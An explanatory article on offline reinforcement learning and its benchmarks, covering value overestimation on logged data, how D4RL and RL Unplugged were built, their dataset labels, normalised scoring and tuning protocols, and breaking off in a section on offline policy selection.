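# Benchmarks for Offline Reinforcement Learning: D4RL, RL Unplugged, and Testing for Risk and Dataset Diversity

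## Learning from logged data and testing the result

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice changes the situation in which the next is made. In its usual, online form, a program learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, observing a reward and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers), the program must learn to make better decisions using only a fixed record of decisions that somebody else made. This approach appeals most in fields such as medicine and driving, where records are plentiful and experiments are dangerous.

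To compare such methods, researchers need shared data and an agreed way to test what a program has learned from it. Two public collections from 2020, D4RL and RL Unplugged, provide both. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) calls them the most widely accepted benchmarks in the field.

### The parts of the problem

A doctor treating an intensive care patient whose blood pressure keeps falling reads the chart every few hours and sets the dose of a drug. The chart at that moment is the state, and the dose is the action. The step from one state to the next, given the action, is a transition. A reward is a number that scores each step. Here it is zero until treatment ends, then positive or negative depending on how well the patient did. The return is the total reward over the course of treatment, which is called an episode. A policy is a rule that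 gives a dose, or a probability for each dose, in every state.

The aim is a policy with the highest expected return. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial that much later work builds on, write it as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where π is the policy, H the length of the episode and γ a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The expectation is an average over everything that chance might do, which matters later on.

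An online learner would try doses and see what happened, but an offline learner has only a dataset, in which each row holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Whoever chose the recorded actions is called the behaviour policy. In the hospital, that means all the doctors on the ward taken together, and the learner often has no description of how they decided. Offline learning studies of sepsis treatment and ventilator use have drawn on MIMIC-III, a collection of about 60,000 intensive-care records. Levine and colleagues argue that offline learning may be the only option in such settings, since nobody would let a half-trained policy treat a patient. They also warn that hospital records lean towards serious cases. A naive learner can conclude that drugs cause death, simply because healthy people do not receive them.

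### How value estimates go wrong offline

Many reinforcement learning methods work through a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return that will follow from taking action a in state s. With good values the policy is easy to find: in each state, take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, the classic method, fits these values by nudging Q(s, a) towards a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

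that is, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The method thus builds each estimate on other estimates, a practice known as bootstrapping.

The learner can fail on logged data by overestimating an action the data doesn't contain. Suppose that for patients in some state B, the records show an average return of 4 for a dose of one unit and 6 for two units. No doctor ever gave three units in that state, with good reason, since the true average return for that dose is −10. The learner fits a smooth function, normally a neural network, to the records. This function extends the trend from 4 to 6 and predicts 8 for three units.

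The records also contain two choices in an earlier state A. Moving the patient to an ordinary ward gave an average return of 6. Keeping the patient in intensive care gave no immediate reward and led to state B. With γ at 0.9, intensive care is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 if the doctor then gives two units, so the ward is better. But the maximum in the target selects the imaginary 8, so the learner computes 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for intensive care.

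| Choice | In the records? | True value, choosing well afterwards | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B, one unit | yes | 4 | 4 |
| State B, two units | yes | 6 | 6 |
| State B, three units | no | −10 | 8 |
| State A, move to ward | yes | 6 | 6 |
| State A, stay in intensive care | yes | 5.4 | 7.2 |

The learned policy keeps the patient in intensive care, gives three units, and earns 0.9 × (−10) = −9 when it could have earned 6. One wrong guess about an unrecorded dose led to a bad decision in a state where the records covered both options.

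The error does harm only because it is an overestimate. Had the network guessed −3 for three units, the guess would have been wrong but harmless, because the maximum would not have selected it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how maximisation selects the optimistic error and bootstrapping then propagates it. An online program would correct the mistake by trying three units, observing the −10 and lowering its estimate. Offline, no record contradicts the estimate of 8. The function already fits every record perfectly, and more records from the same doctors would not fill the gap.

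In an experiment that Levine and colleagues reproduce, Kumar and colleagues (2019) showed the effect in a simulated running robot by training soft actor-critic, a standard online method, on a fixed log. Its return rose at first, then fell sharply with further training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that the cause was not ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises a small sample.

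Over-estimated values are one consequence of distribution shift, the mismatch between the states and actions in the dataset and those the learned policy would reach. Another, which appears only on deployment, is that errors compound. A small error takes the policy to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it errs more and drifts further. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a known result on imitation. Suppose a learner is given the correct action for every recorded state but still errs with probability ε on states like those. Over an episode of H steps, the best available bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε. If it could also collect correct actions for the states its own policy visits, the bound would grow as Hε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is one mistake in the whole episode.

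### Staying close to the data

Copying the doctors' decisions would avoid the problem, but a policy has to differ from the log somewhere to improve on it. Some distribution shift is therefore unavoidable, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes. Methods differ in how much shift they allow and how they limit it. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the dominant principle has been conservatism, which means treating whatever the data does not support as probably bad. The main families of methods are these.

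- Behavioural cloning trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. It largely avoids distribution shift, but *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it often cannot beat the behaviour policy it copies.
- Policy constraint methods learn values but hold the policy near the recorded actions. TD3+BC, for instance, adds a copying term to a standard online algorithm.
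- Conservative value methods push down the values of actions missing from the log. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the highest values in each state and raises those of recorded actions.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never evaluates an unrecorded action. It replaces the maximum in the target with an expectile, a generalisation of the mean that weights outcomes above and below it unequally, and so approximates the best action the log contains.
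- Ensemble methods train several value functions and subtract a penalty where they disagree.
- Model-based methods learn a model of the environment from the log, train the policy inside it, and often cut the reward where the model is likely to be wrong.

In the hospital example, any method that lowers the value of three units below 6 corrects both decisions. The maximum in state B falls back to 6, the value of staying in intensive care returns to 5.4, and the policy sends the patient to the ward.

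The same pessimism would have hidden the best treatment if three units had truly been worth 9, and nobody could have discovered the mistake from the log. Levine and colleagues suspected in 2020 that excessive pessimism was one of the larger obstacles to better benchmark scores. Constraints can also be too tight. If the logged actions were chosen at random, the log includes every action and there is little risk, but a constraint that makes the policy resemble the behaviour policy would still keep it nearly random. Some researchers therefore prefer to limit only which actions the policy may take, leaving it free to choose among them.

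### Two kinds of uncertainty

The value of 8 was wrong because nobody had tried the dose. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data, and a few hundred records of patients on three units would be enough to correct the estimate. The pessimistic methods above guard against this uncertainty, directly or indirectly. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links it to over-estimation, arguing that unfamiliar actions carry more epistemic uncertainty and therefore larger errors, which accumulate over repeated updates. Epistemic uncertainty is hard to measure because value functions trained on the same log may agree with one another and all be wrong. Prudencio and colleagues report that simple ensembles show too little diversity and underestimate the uncertainty.

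Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment itself. Suppose the average return of 6 for two units comes from nine patients in ten who recover well, with a return of 8, and one in ten who reacts badly, with a return of −12 (0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 12 = 6). More records would give a more precise estimate of the one-in-ten rate but would not reduce the next patient's risk. If one unit gives 4 every time, a cautious doctor might prefer it. A method that maximises the expected return still chooses two units, because it compares only averages. Ranking the doses by a measure of bad outcomes, such as CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average return over the worst given fraction of episodes, would put one unit first.

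So a method can avoid every unfamiliar dose without guarding against the bad reaction. Copying only the episodes that ended well also fails when outcomes are random. Filtering by return would keep the nine recoveries and drop the bad reaction, making two units look like a guaranteed return of 8. Prudencio and colleagues note more generally that good behaviour is hard to distinguish from lucky behaviour in a random environment. Value functions help because they average over random outcomes.

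### Why the test takes place in a simulator

The log is a poor way to evaluate a new policy because it records the outcomes of the doctors' choices, and the new policy would make different ones. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) considered two ways to test on real data and found neither suitable for a shared benchmark.

One way to test a learned policy is to run it in the real system. This is the most faithful test, but it is hard to standardise, and few research groups have equal access to a hospital ward or a fleet of robots. The other is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from logs alone. Its basic method is to reweight the logged outcomes. If the logging system showed an advertisement one time in a hundred and the new policy would always show it, each click on it counts a hundred times. With correct probabilities and enough data, the estimate is right on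 average, but it is very noisy because a few clicks with very large weights can greatly change the total.

The D4RL paper's example comes from online advertising. The advertising company Criteo released logs of over 103 million ad impressions in which the system had picked products for banner ads partly at random and recorded the probability of each pick, which is about as favourable as real logs get. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) describe the data in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* and measure how the noise in the estimates grows. For banners with a single product, they estimated the logging policy's click rate at 53.6 per 10,000, give or take 0.13. For a policy that picked products uniformly at random, the estimate was 48.0, give or take 6.3, a margin almost fifty times wider. With two products, the random policy's margin rose to 10.6. The largest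 single weight in the six-product data was above 10¹⁵. Lefortier and colleagues compared learning methods only on single-product banners.

In 2017 a competition at the NeurIPS conference asked entrants to learn an ad-placement policy from Criteo's logs, and its organisers scored the entries by off-policy evaluation. Fu and colleagues report that, despite the size of the dataset, the top entries were not statistically distinguishable from the baseline. *Approaching the Ad Placement Problem with Online Linear Classification* (Grigorev, 2017), the winner's account, gives the winning score as 55.6 with a standard deviation of 4.1, and the next three as 54.6, 54.3 and 54.1. The gaps between these scores are much smaller than the standard deviation. The paper lists no baseline score, so it supports a tie among the top entries more directly than a tie with the baseline. Grigorev also found that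 the score favoured confident predictions, and adjusted the model's output so that its top candidate received most of the probability.

These problems are worse for sequences of decisions, because the weights multiply from step to step. Choosing an advertisement is a single decision, but a course of treatment involves many. If a policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose each recorded dose, an episode with ten decisions gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Doctors also do not record the probabilities of their choices, so an evaluator would have to estimate them.

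Each D4RL task pairs a fixed training dataset, typically a million steps long, with a simulator for testing, an arrangement its designers call a compromise. The learner does not use the simulator during training. Afterwards, the researcher runs the finished policy in the simulator for a number of episodes and averages the returns. This method can test any policy, however much its actions differ from those in the log, and any laboratory can repeat the test.

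Relying on simulators limits the benchmark to settings that already have good ones, which for D4RL are mostly robots, traffic and driving. Fu and colleagues left out recommender systems because the available simulators used stylised models of users that the research community had not yet tested thoroughly. They also say their suite does not explore in depth the kind of randomness found in financial markets, healthcare and advertising. None of its tasks resembles the case of the intensive-care patient with a one-in-ten chance of a bad reaction.

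## How D4RL was built and how it scores a policy

Before 2020, research groups usually made their own test data for offline RL. They trained an agent online in a simulator, then kept either the experience it had gathered during training or data recorded from one partly trained version. Fu and colleagues argued that logs outside the laboratory seldom look like this, because they come from people, hand-written control software or a mix of sources, and were often recorded for a different task. An earlier comparison by Wu, Tucker and Nachum had also found that the usual datasets could not distinguish simple methods from newer ones.

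D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning) has 42 datasets in seven domains, each a family of related simulated tasks. Several datasets often share one simulator, so researchers can compare how well a method performs on different logs of the same task.

### The properties behind the design

Fu and colleagues listed features that make real logs hard to learn from, then chose or generated data to cover them.

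Some logs are narrow, meaning they show only one or a few ways of behaving. A controller that always takes the same action in the same state produces a narrow log, and so does a consistent expert. Fu and colleagues explain that expert records can be hard to learn from because they often lack the mistakes that would show a learner what to avoid. The unrecorded dose of three units in the hospital example was a gap of this kind.

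Other logs are undirected or multitask, meaning the people or programs in them were pursuing something other than the task at hand. Conversations from the internet, for example, might help to train a travel assistant even if hardly any of the speakers were booking a flight. The useful material comes in pieces that the learner has to join together, which Fu and colleagues call stitching.

For example, suppose a log of walks through a building contains two routes. One person walked from A to B and on to a dead end, and received no reward. Another walked from E to B and on to the exit C, where the reward is 1. Q-learning gives the step from B to C a value of 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its target for the step from A to B is then 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The learned policy therefore goes from A to B to C, a route that nobody in the log walked.

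Simpler methods miss this route. Valuing each step by the return of the walk in which it occurred would give the step from A to B a value of zero. Copying only the successful walks would discard the only record that starts at A. Copying every walk would lead the learner to B and then toward the dead end half the time. Q-learning finds the route by bootstrapping, which also carried the imaginary 8 back to an earlier decision in the hospital. A method that avoids bootstrapping for safety cannot stitch walks together this way.

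Sparse rewards are given only on success, for instance when a robot reaches a goal. An online learner must find the reward by exploring and then work out which of many earlier steps deserve credit for it. An offline learner trains on a fixed log and doesn't explore, so a sparse-reward dataset tests credit assignment by itself.

Suboptimal data contains no examples of the best behaviour, so imitation alone falls short. Most earlier datasets already had this property.

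Many methods also assume that the behaviour policy is Markovian, which means that it picks each action from the current state alone. Much real behaviour breaks this assumption because people and planners remember things. For example, a controller may turn left or right at a junction depending on its destination. If the log does not record the destination, it contains both turns from the same state. A policy network that can express only one preferred direction, with some spread around it, fits the average of the two, which leads into the wall. Fu and colleagues call behaviour non-representable when the learner's policy network cannot reproduce it. Such behaviour is especially harmful to methods that need the probability of each recorded action, such as the reweighting used in off-policy evaluation.

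Finally, the designers wanted realistic domains. They had ruled out real hospitals and real cars, so they chose widely used simulators and, where possible, data from people or from mathematical models of human behaviour.

### The seven domains

| Domain | Task | Source of the data | Steps per dataset | Properties it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | Move a ball to a fixed goal in a flat maze | Route planner and hand-written controller | 1, 2 or 4 million, rising with maze size | Undirected, non-Markovian |
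| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze | Trained walking policy that follows the planner's route | 1 million | Undirected, non-Markovian, sparse rewards |
| Gym-MuJoCo | Make a simulated robot run or hop | Policies trained online, or untrained | 100,930 to 2 million | Suboptimal, narrow |
| Adroit | Use a robot hand to hammer a nail, open a door, twirl a pen or move a ball | Human demonstrators, imitators of them, and trained experts | 5,000 to 1 million | Narrow, non-representable, sparse rewards, realistic |
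| FrankaKitchen | Use a robot arm to arrange objects in a kitchen | Human demonstrators | 3,680 or 136,950 | Undirected, realistic |
| Flow | Steer automated cars so that traffic keeps moving | Model of human driving, or random accelerations | 1 million | Non-representable, realistic |
| CARLA | Drive a car from camera images | Hand-written driving controllers | 100,000 or 2 million | Partly hidden state, non-representable, undirected, realistic |

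The mazes test stitching most directly. In Maze2D, a program picks a random goal, a planner finds a series of waypoints leading to it, and a simple feedback controller pushes the ball from one waypoint to the next. When the ball reaches the goal, the program picks another. The test always uses one fixed goal, so few of the logged trajectories lead there. The controller is non-Markovian because it remembers which waypoints it has passed. AntMaze replaces the ball with an eight-jointed robot and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 before that.

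The kitchen also tests stitching. Its "complete" dataset shows the robot performing every required subtask in order. In the "partial" dataset, some recordings solve the whole task, so an imitator could succeed by picking out the right ones. No recording in the "mixed" dataset solves the whole task, so the learner has to assemble it from fragments. Two recordings of a nine-jointed arm rarely pass through the same position, whereas routes through a maze can cross. Fu and colleagues therefore expected the learner to need some ability to generalise to states outside the log, as well as to join recordings.

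Flow has two road layouts, a ring and a merge. The "human" drivers in its data follow the intelligent driver model, a formula traffic researchers use to describe how people speed up and brake. In CARLA, the learner receives 48-by-48-pixel images from the driver's viewpoint, so it never sees the whole state of the road. One CARLA task is to follow a lane around a figure of eight. The other is to reach a place in a small town, and the car in that dataset turned at random at each junction. The full town dataset takes up more than 30 gigabytes, and the designers used a sample of 100,000 steps in their experiments.

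### What the dataset names mean

Most published D4RL scores have labels such as "hopper-medium-replay". The first word names the simulator and the rest describes how the data was generated. In the Gym-MuJoCo domain, the simulators are HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, three simplified running or hopping robots. D4RL's designers trained policies for them with soft actor-critic, an online method.

- Random data comes from a policy network with random initial weights, which acts for 1 million steps.
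- Medium data comes from a policy whose training the designers stopped early. They froze it at that point and recorded 1 million steps of its behaviour.
- Medium-replay data is the training history of such a policy. It holds everything in the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which soft actor-critic learns, up to the moment when the policy reached the medium level.
- Medium-expert data combines equal amounts of medium data and data from a fully trained expert, 2 million steps in all.

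The medium-replay sets are much smaller than the others because they hold only the experience the online learner had stored by the time it reached medium performance. In the original release, they had 101,000 steps for HalfCheetah, 100,930 for Walker2d and 200,920 for Hopper. Switching from medium to medium-replay therefore changes the dataset's size, variety of behaviour and average quality together.

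D4RL scores a policy on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert. In the first experiments, policies trained to copy the medium data scored 36 on HalfCheetah and 29 on Hopper, so "medium" in these two tasks means roughly a third of the way from random to expert.

The labels in the Adroit domain refer to the robot hand's teachers.

- Human data consists of 25 demonstrations per task by a person, between 5,000 and 11,310 steps in total.
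- Expert data comes from a policy that learned first from the demonstrations and then by online reinforcement learning. It has 1 million steps, or 500,000 for the pen task.
- Cloned data imitates a practitioner who has a few demonstrations and wants more. The designers trained an imitation policy on the demonstrations, ran it, and mixed its recordings half and half with the demonstrations, to the same totals as the expert data.

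The cloned dataset for the hammer task has 1 million steps, but the human demonstrations contain only 11,310. An even mixture would need 500,000 demonstration steps, so it would have to repeat each demonstration about 44 times. A cloned dataset therefore has many rows but little independent human experience. D4RL's *Dataset Reproducibility Guide* gives the commands for generating most of the data, but its entry for the cloned sets is still marked as to do.

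AntMaze has two further labels. In "diverse" data, the robot walks from a random start to a random goal. The label describes how the designers chose the starts and goals, not a measurement of how much of the maze the robot covered. In "play" data, the robot walks between places the designers picked by hand, which may not include the test goal. The smallest maze also has a plain version, in which the robot walks from a fixed start to a fixed goal.

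### The normalised score

Raw returns mean different things in different simulators. A return of 3,000 is nearly expert for Hopper and poor for HalfCheetah. D4RL therefore rescales each return with two reference points:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{policy's return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

The random return is the average over 100 episodes in which every action is drawn uniformly at random. A policy that matches this return scores 0, and one that matches the expert's scores 100.

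The paper's appendix gives raw and normalised results side by side, so the calculation is easy to follow for HalfCheetah. The expert's average return is 12,135.0. The appendix does not print the random return, but its pairs of raw and normalised numbers imply about −280. Behavioural cloning on the medium data earned 4,196.4, so its score is

$$100 \times \frac{4196.4 - (-280)}{12135.0 - (-280)} = 100 \times \frac{4476.4}{12415} \approx 36.1$$

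which matches the published figure. One point on this scale is worth about 124 units of return in HalfCheetah. In Hopper, where the expert earns 3,234.3 and a random policy about −20, a point is worth about 33. An improvement of 500 in raw return would add 4 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

The expert differs by domain. For Gym-MuJoCo it is a soft actor-critic agent trained online, and for Adroit it is the policy trained on demonstrations and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. For Maze2D and Flow it is the hand-written controller that produced the data. For AntMaze, FrankaKitchen and CARLA, Fu and colleagues estimated the highest possible score and used that instead.

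Scores can therefore be above 100 or below 0. In the first experiments, one method scored 196.4 on a Flow merging task, nearly doubling the controller's lead over random driving, and behavioural cloning scored 125.6 on the expert data for the hammer task. On the Flow ring task, one method scored −91.2, far worse than accelerating at random.

In AntMaze the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the normalised score is the success rate as a percentage. A score of 61.2 means that the robot reached the goal in about 61% of test episodes. The kitchen environment gives credit for partial success. A raw return of 2.0 there corresponds to a score of about 51, which implies a maximum return of 4. A score near 50 can therefore come from a robot that completes half of the task in every episode but never finishes it.

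D4RL scores the undiscounted return, the sum of rewards, although most learning methods use a discount factor during training. It also averages over episodes before rescaling, so two policies with the same average get the same score even if one fails far more often.

### Tuning tasks and evaluation tasks

Every offline method has hyperparameters, settings that the researcher fixes before training, such as how strongly CQL lowers the values of unrecorded actions. Results depend heavily on these settings. In earlier studies, researchers tried many settings, ran the resulting policies in the simulator and kept the best. Fu and colleagues objected that a hospital or a car maker could not do this, and that the published results therefore overstated how well a method would perform in use.

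D4RL proposes splitting its tasks into training tasks and evaluation tasks. Researchers may use the simulator to tune a method on the training tasks, but must then report its performance on the evaluation tasks without further tuning.

| Domain | Tune on | Report on |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D | The three standard mazes | Separate "eval" versions of the three mazes |
| AntMaze | The six standard datasets | Separate "eval" versions of the six |
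| Adroit | Pen, door | Hammer, relocate (moving the ball) |
| Gym-MuJoCo | HalfCheetah, Walker2d | Hopper, Ant |

Yet Prudencio and colleagues write in their 2022 survey that D4RL does not impose a particular evaluation protocol. The two accounts are compatible, because the division was a recommendation that the benchmark did not enforce. The division covered only four of the seven domains, and some of the datasets it assigned to evaluation, such as those for Ant and the "eval" mazes, are missing from the paper's own inventory. Fu and colleagues did not apply it to their first results, for which they mostly kept each method's default settings and listed all the tasks together. The project's README, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, explains how to load the data and compute a score but does not mention the division.

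Later work largely did not follow D4RL's evaluation protocol. The documentation of robomimic, a software library for teaching robots from recorded data, is typical in listing HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d results side by side without separating tasks for tuning from tasks for reporting. Prudencio and colleagues describe the usual practice as training for a fixed number of steps with chosen settings and then running the last policy in the simulator.

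Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) went much further in tuning. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, they searched for good settings separately for each combination of method and dataset, across 114 datasets. That is a reasonable way to find each method's best performance. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to measure how well a method does on a new problem with settings carried over from old ones, which requires separate tasks for tuning and evaluation. Readers of D4RL tables have to check which kind of result they are looking at.

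### First results

Fu and colleagues tested behavioural cloning, soft actor-critic and a range of methods designed for offline learning. They trained each method for 500,000 updates and averaged the results over three random seeds.

The methods did best on data from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The better ones matched the expert when trained on expert data, and when trained on medium data they outperformed the policy that produced it. In HalfCheetah, copying the medium data scored 36.1, CQL scored 44.4, and a version of BRAC, which penalises departures from the behaviour policy, scored 46.3. Ordinary soft actor-critic, trained on the same data without any safeguard, scored −4.3, slightly worse than acting at random. Fu and colleagues were not surprised that the methods succeeded here, because researchers had developed them on this kind of data.

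Mixed data was harder to learn from. Half of the medium-expert log for HalfCheetah, a million steps, comes from an expert, yet behavioural cloning scored 35.8 on it, no better than on the medium data alone. Fu and colleagues conclude that the algorithms did about as well on the mixture as on medium data, except in Hopper, where behavioural cloning reached 111.9. Their HalfCheetah results are somewhat better than that summary suggests. CQL rose from 44.4 on medium data to 62.4 on the mixture, and BCQ, which only considers actions similar to recorded ones, rose from 40.7 to 64.7. Both still scored well below the expert.

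AntMaze results depended on the size of the maze. In the smallest, behavioural cloning reached the goal in 65% of episodes and CQL in 74%. On the medium maze with play data, CQL succeeded 61.2% of the time and every other method scored zero. On the large maze, also with play data, CQL succeeded 15.8% of the time and BCQ 6.7%, while the rest scored zero. Online soft actor-critic, which had to find the goal by itself, scored zero on all the AntMaze tasks. Fu and colleagues took this as a sign that offline learning can avoid the exploration problem, since a log may contain successes that an untrained agent would rarely reach by chance.

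In the smallest Maze2D maze, soft actor-critic trained offline without any safeguard scored 88.2, while behavioural cloning scored 3.8 and CQL 5.7, contrary to the usual advice that offline learners need a safeguard. A likely reason is that the planner's log covers so much of a small maze that there are few unrecorded actions for the learner to misjudge, while methods that stay close to the log copy journeys to the wrong places. The advantage disappeared as the maze grew. In the largest maze, soft actor-critic scored −1.9, and the best method, again a version of BRAC, reached only 40.6.

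Methods did poorly on human demonstrations, especially for the robot hand. When the task was to pick up and move a ball, behavioural cloning scored 101.3 with expert data, 0.0 with human data and −0.1 with cloned data, and no method scored above 0.2 on the last two. Fu and colleagues suggest that the field needs methods that learn from less data. The number of rows doesn't explain the cloned result, though, because the cloned log has a million rows, as many as the expert log, but doesn't contain many different successful attempts.

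On the kitchen tasks, CQL scored 43.8 on the complete dataset, 49.8 on the partial one and 51.0 on the mixed one, the reverse of the intended order of difficulty. The complete dataset has only 3,680 steps, while the others have 136,950 each, which may explain the reversal. Because the score gives credit for partial completion, the 51.0 on the mixed dataset does not prove that the robot ever stitched together a full solution.

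No method made much progress on the CARLA town, where the best score was 1.9. Low scores on tasks this hard could mean that the logs don't contain enough information, so Fu and colleagues checked. They plotted the recorded journeys and found that they passed through each lane or corridor several times. They also reasoned that AntMaze should be solvable because its data came from the same planner as the data for Maze2D, which most methods could solve. But most methods did badly in the large version of Maze2D, which weakens this argument. CQL's successes in the large AntMaze are better evidence that a solution exists.

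### Later versions and the move to Minari

The D4RL datasets have changed since these experiments. According to the README, a second generation of Gym-MuJoCo datasets, labelled v2, corrected Hopper's performance and the stored positions and velocities of the robots' joints. Omi and colleagues point out that papers have sometimes copied scores from one version into a comparison with another. The reference returns did not change, at least for HalfCheetah. robomimic reports a BCQ return of 5,535 on the v2 medium data and a score of 46.8, which is what the formula gives with the old references. BCQ scored 40.7 on the original data in the first experiments, so a table that mixed the two scores would compare results from different datasets and different code.

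Scores also depend on the simulator software. The robomimic developers found that a few of their HalfCheetah results differed from published ones, and suspected the cause was a newer version of the software that connects the physics engine to Python.

D4RL's maintainers have stopped developing it and now work within the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that looks after much of the open-source software for reinforcement learning. The README directs users to two newer projects, Gymnasium-Robotics for the simulators and Minari for the data. Farama Foundation's *Announcing Minari* (2023) presented Minari as a common format, programming interface and public collection for offline datasets, and announced that it would replace D4RL. The maintainers decided not to carry Flow over, on the grounds that hardly anybody had used it. Omi and colleagues observe that most later studies leave out both Flow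 and CARLA, so in practice "D4RL" usually means the other five domains or fewer.

Minari is still under active development. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*, its first official datasets, which the developers re-created from D4RL, came out in May 2023, and a function for computing D4RL-style scores followed that July. Version 0.6.0 came out on 13 November 2026.

Re-creating a dataset does not reproduce it exactly. The rebuilt AntMaze data again combines a planner with a walking policy, but the walking policy is new, according to Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* page. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for Gymnasium-Robotics also list differences in configuration between the new maze, hand and kitchen simulators and the originals. Omi and colleagues warn that absolute scores may not match older reports for such reasons, and give CQL on AntMaze as an example.

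The familiar labels can also mislead, so a score on "HalfCheetah medium" means little until the reader knows which collection it refers to. Minari's newer running-robot data is separate from D4RL's, and Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo Half Cheetah* lists simple, medium and expert datasets but no medium-replay or medium-expert. Its medium data comes from a policy trained with the TQC algorithm for 6 million steps, which Farama Foundation's *Medium* page describes as running fast and never falling over. D4RL's medium policy was a soft actor-critic agent whose training was stopped early.

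The scoring scale may also differ. Minari supplies random and expert reference returns only for the datasets it took over from D4RL, so Omi and colleagues defined their own for all 114 of their datasets. They use each dataset's average return as its expert return and report scores as fractions, with 1 in place of 100. A policy that only matches the average episode in a medium dataset therefore scores 1 on their scale, but it might score about 40 on D4RL's, where the reference is a fully trained expert whose behaviour is absent from the medium dataset.

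## How RL Unplugged was built and how it differs

D4RL's designers worried most about where logs come from, while the DeepMind and Google Brain researchers who built RL Unplugged the same year were more concerned that offline RL results were hard to reproduce. In *RL Unplugged*, Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues (2020) report trouble implementing soft actor-critic and scaling up BCQ and BRAC, and they point to papers that left out rival methods for similar reasons. They therefore put all their data in one format and published reference results with it. Each row holds a state, action, reward, next state and next action, and tasks that require memory come with longer sequences. The suite is called "unplugged" because a method can learn from it without interacting with an environment.

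### Sixty-six tasks in four families

| Family | Tasks | What the policy observes | Actions | Online method behind the data | Data per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari 2600 | 46 games | Screen images, four frames at a time | Discrete, at most 18 | DQN | 250 million transitions |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 9 | 5 to 67 numbers such as joint positions and speeds | 1 to 21 continuous numbers | D4PG, or V-MPO for two tasks | 40 to 3,000 episodes |
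| DeepMind Locomotion | 7 | Body sensors and a 64-by-64-pixel camera on the body | 38 or 56 continuous numbers | Three or five online methods | 2,000 or 4,000 episodes |
| Real-World RL suite | 4 | Joint positions and speeds, sometimes delayed or noisy | 1 to 21 continuous numbers | DMPO | 100 to 20,000 episodes |

DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network as the value function. D4PG, V-MPO and DMPO are online methods for continuous actions.

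The control tasks range from swinging a pole upright on a cart to making a humanoid with 21 joints run. Two of them require a robot arm to insert a ball or a peg, and Gulcehre and colleagues knew of no published method that had solved either. The locomotion tasks send a humanoid or a simulated rodent through corridors, gaps and mazes. The camera moves with the body and shows only what lies ahead, so some of these tasks require a policy that remembers what it saw. Later papers often use only the 46 Atari games and the 9 control tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), which studies how the choice of tasks affects comparisons, is one example.

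RL Unplugged's Atari selection leaves out games that are very hard to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and four games that the online DQN agent had played very badly. The logs for the remaining games therefore all contain reasonable play. D4RL has no such filter and includes some datasets on which every method tested failed.

### From training runs to datasets

For each control task, Gulcehre and colleagues trained three agents until they considered the task solved, and recorded all of the training, including the poor early attempts. They used V-MPO for the two insertion tasks because D4PG never solved them. They then sampled from each log and removed two thirds of the successful episodes in the sample so that it wouldn't contain too many good examples.

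Suppose a sample of 300 episodes includes 120 successes. The cut removes 80 of the successes, leaving 40 among 220 episodes, so their share falls from 40% to about 18%. A policy that imitates the log copies mostly failures, while a method that uses the rewards can still learn from the 40 successes. The cut also removes some of the states that only a successful agent reaches. The suite has no uncut versions for comparison, so a researcher cannot tell how much the cut changed the results.

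The locomotion data was thinned in the same way. The humanoid agents reused a motor-skill module trained on motion capture, the closest the suite comes to human data. The Atari logs are much larger because they hold the training histories of five DQN agents per game, with 50 million transitions per agent.

The Real-World RL data follows the method in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020). That paper trained three DMPO agents to convergence, took a snapshot of each at roughly 75% of its final performance, and ran the snapshots to generate the data. The data therefore comes from fixed, mediocre policies, much like D4RL's medium data.

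Two tasks, swinging up the pole and making a two-legged walker walk, appear in both the control and the Real-World RL families. For the walker, the control family has 200 episodes drawn from whole training runs, and the Real-World RL family has 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 from the fixed snapshots. Comparing results across the two families doesn't isolate how the source of the data affects learning, because the amount and quality of the data also differ.

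### Choosing a policy without the simulator

D4RL objects to the usual way of tuning a method, which is to run every candidate policy in the simulator and keep the best. Gulcehre and colleagues call this online policy selection. In offline policy selection, the researcher must choose a policy before using the simulator, then run only that one.

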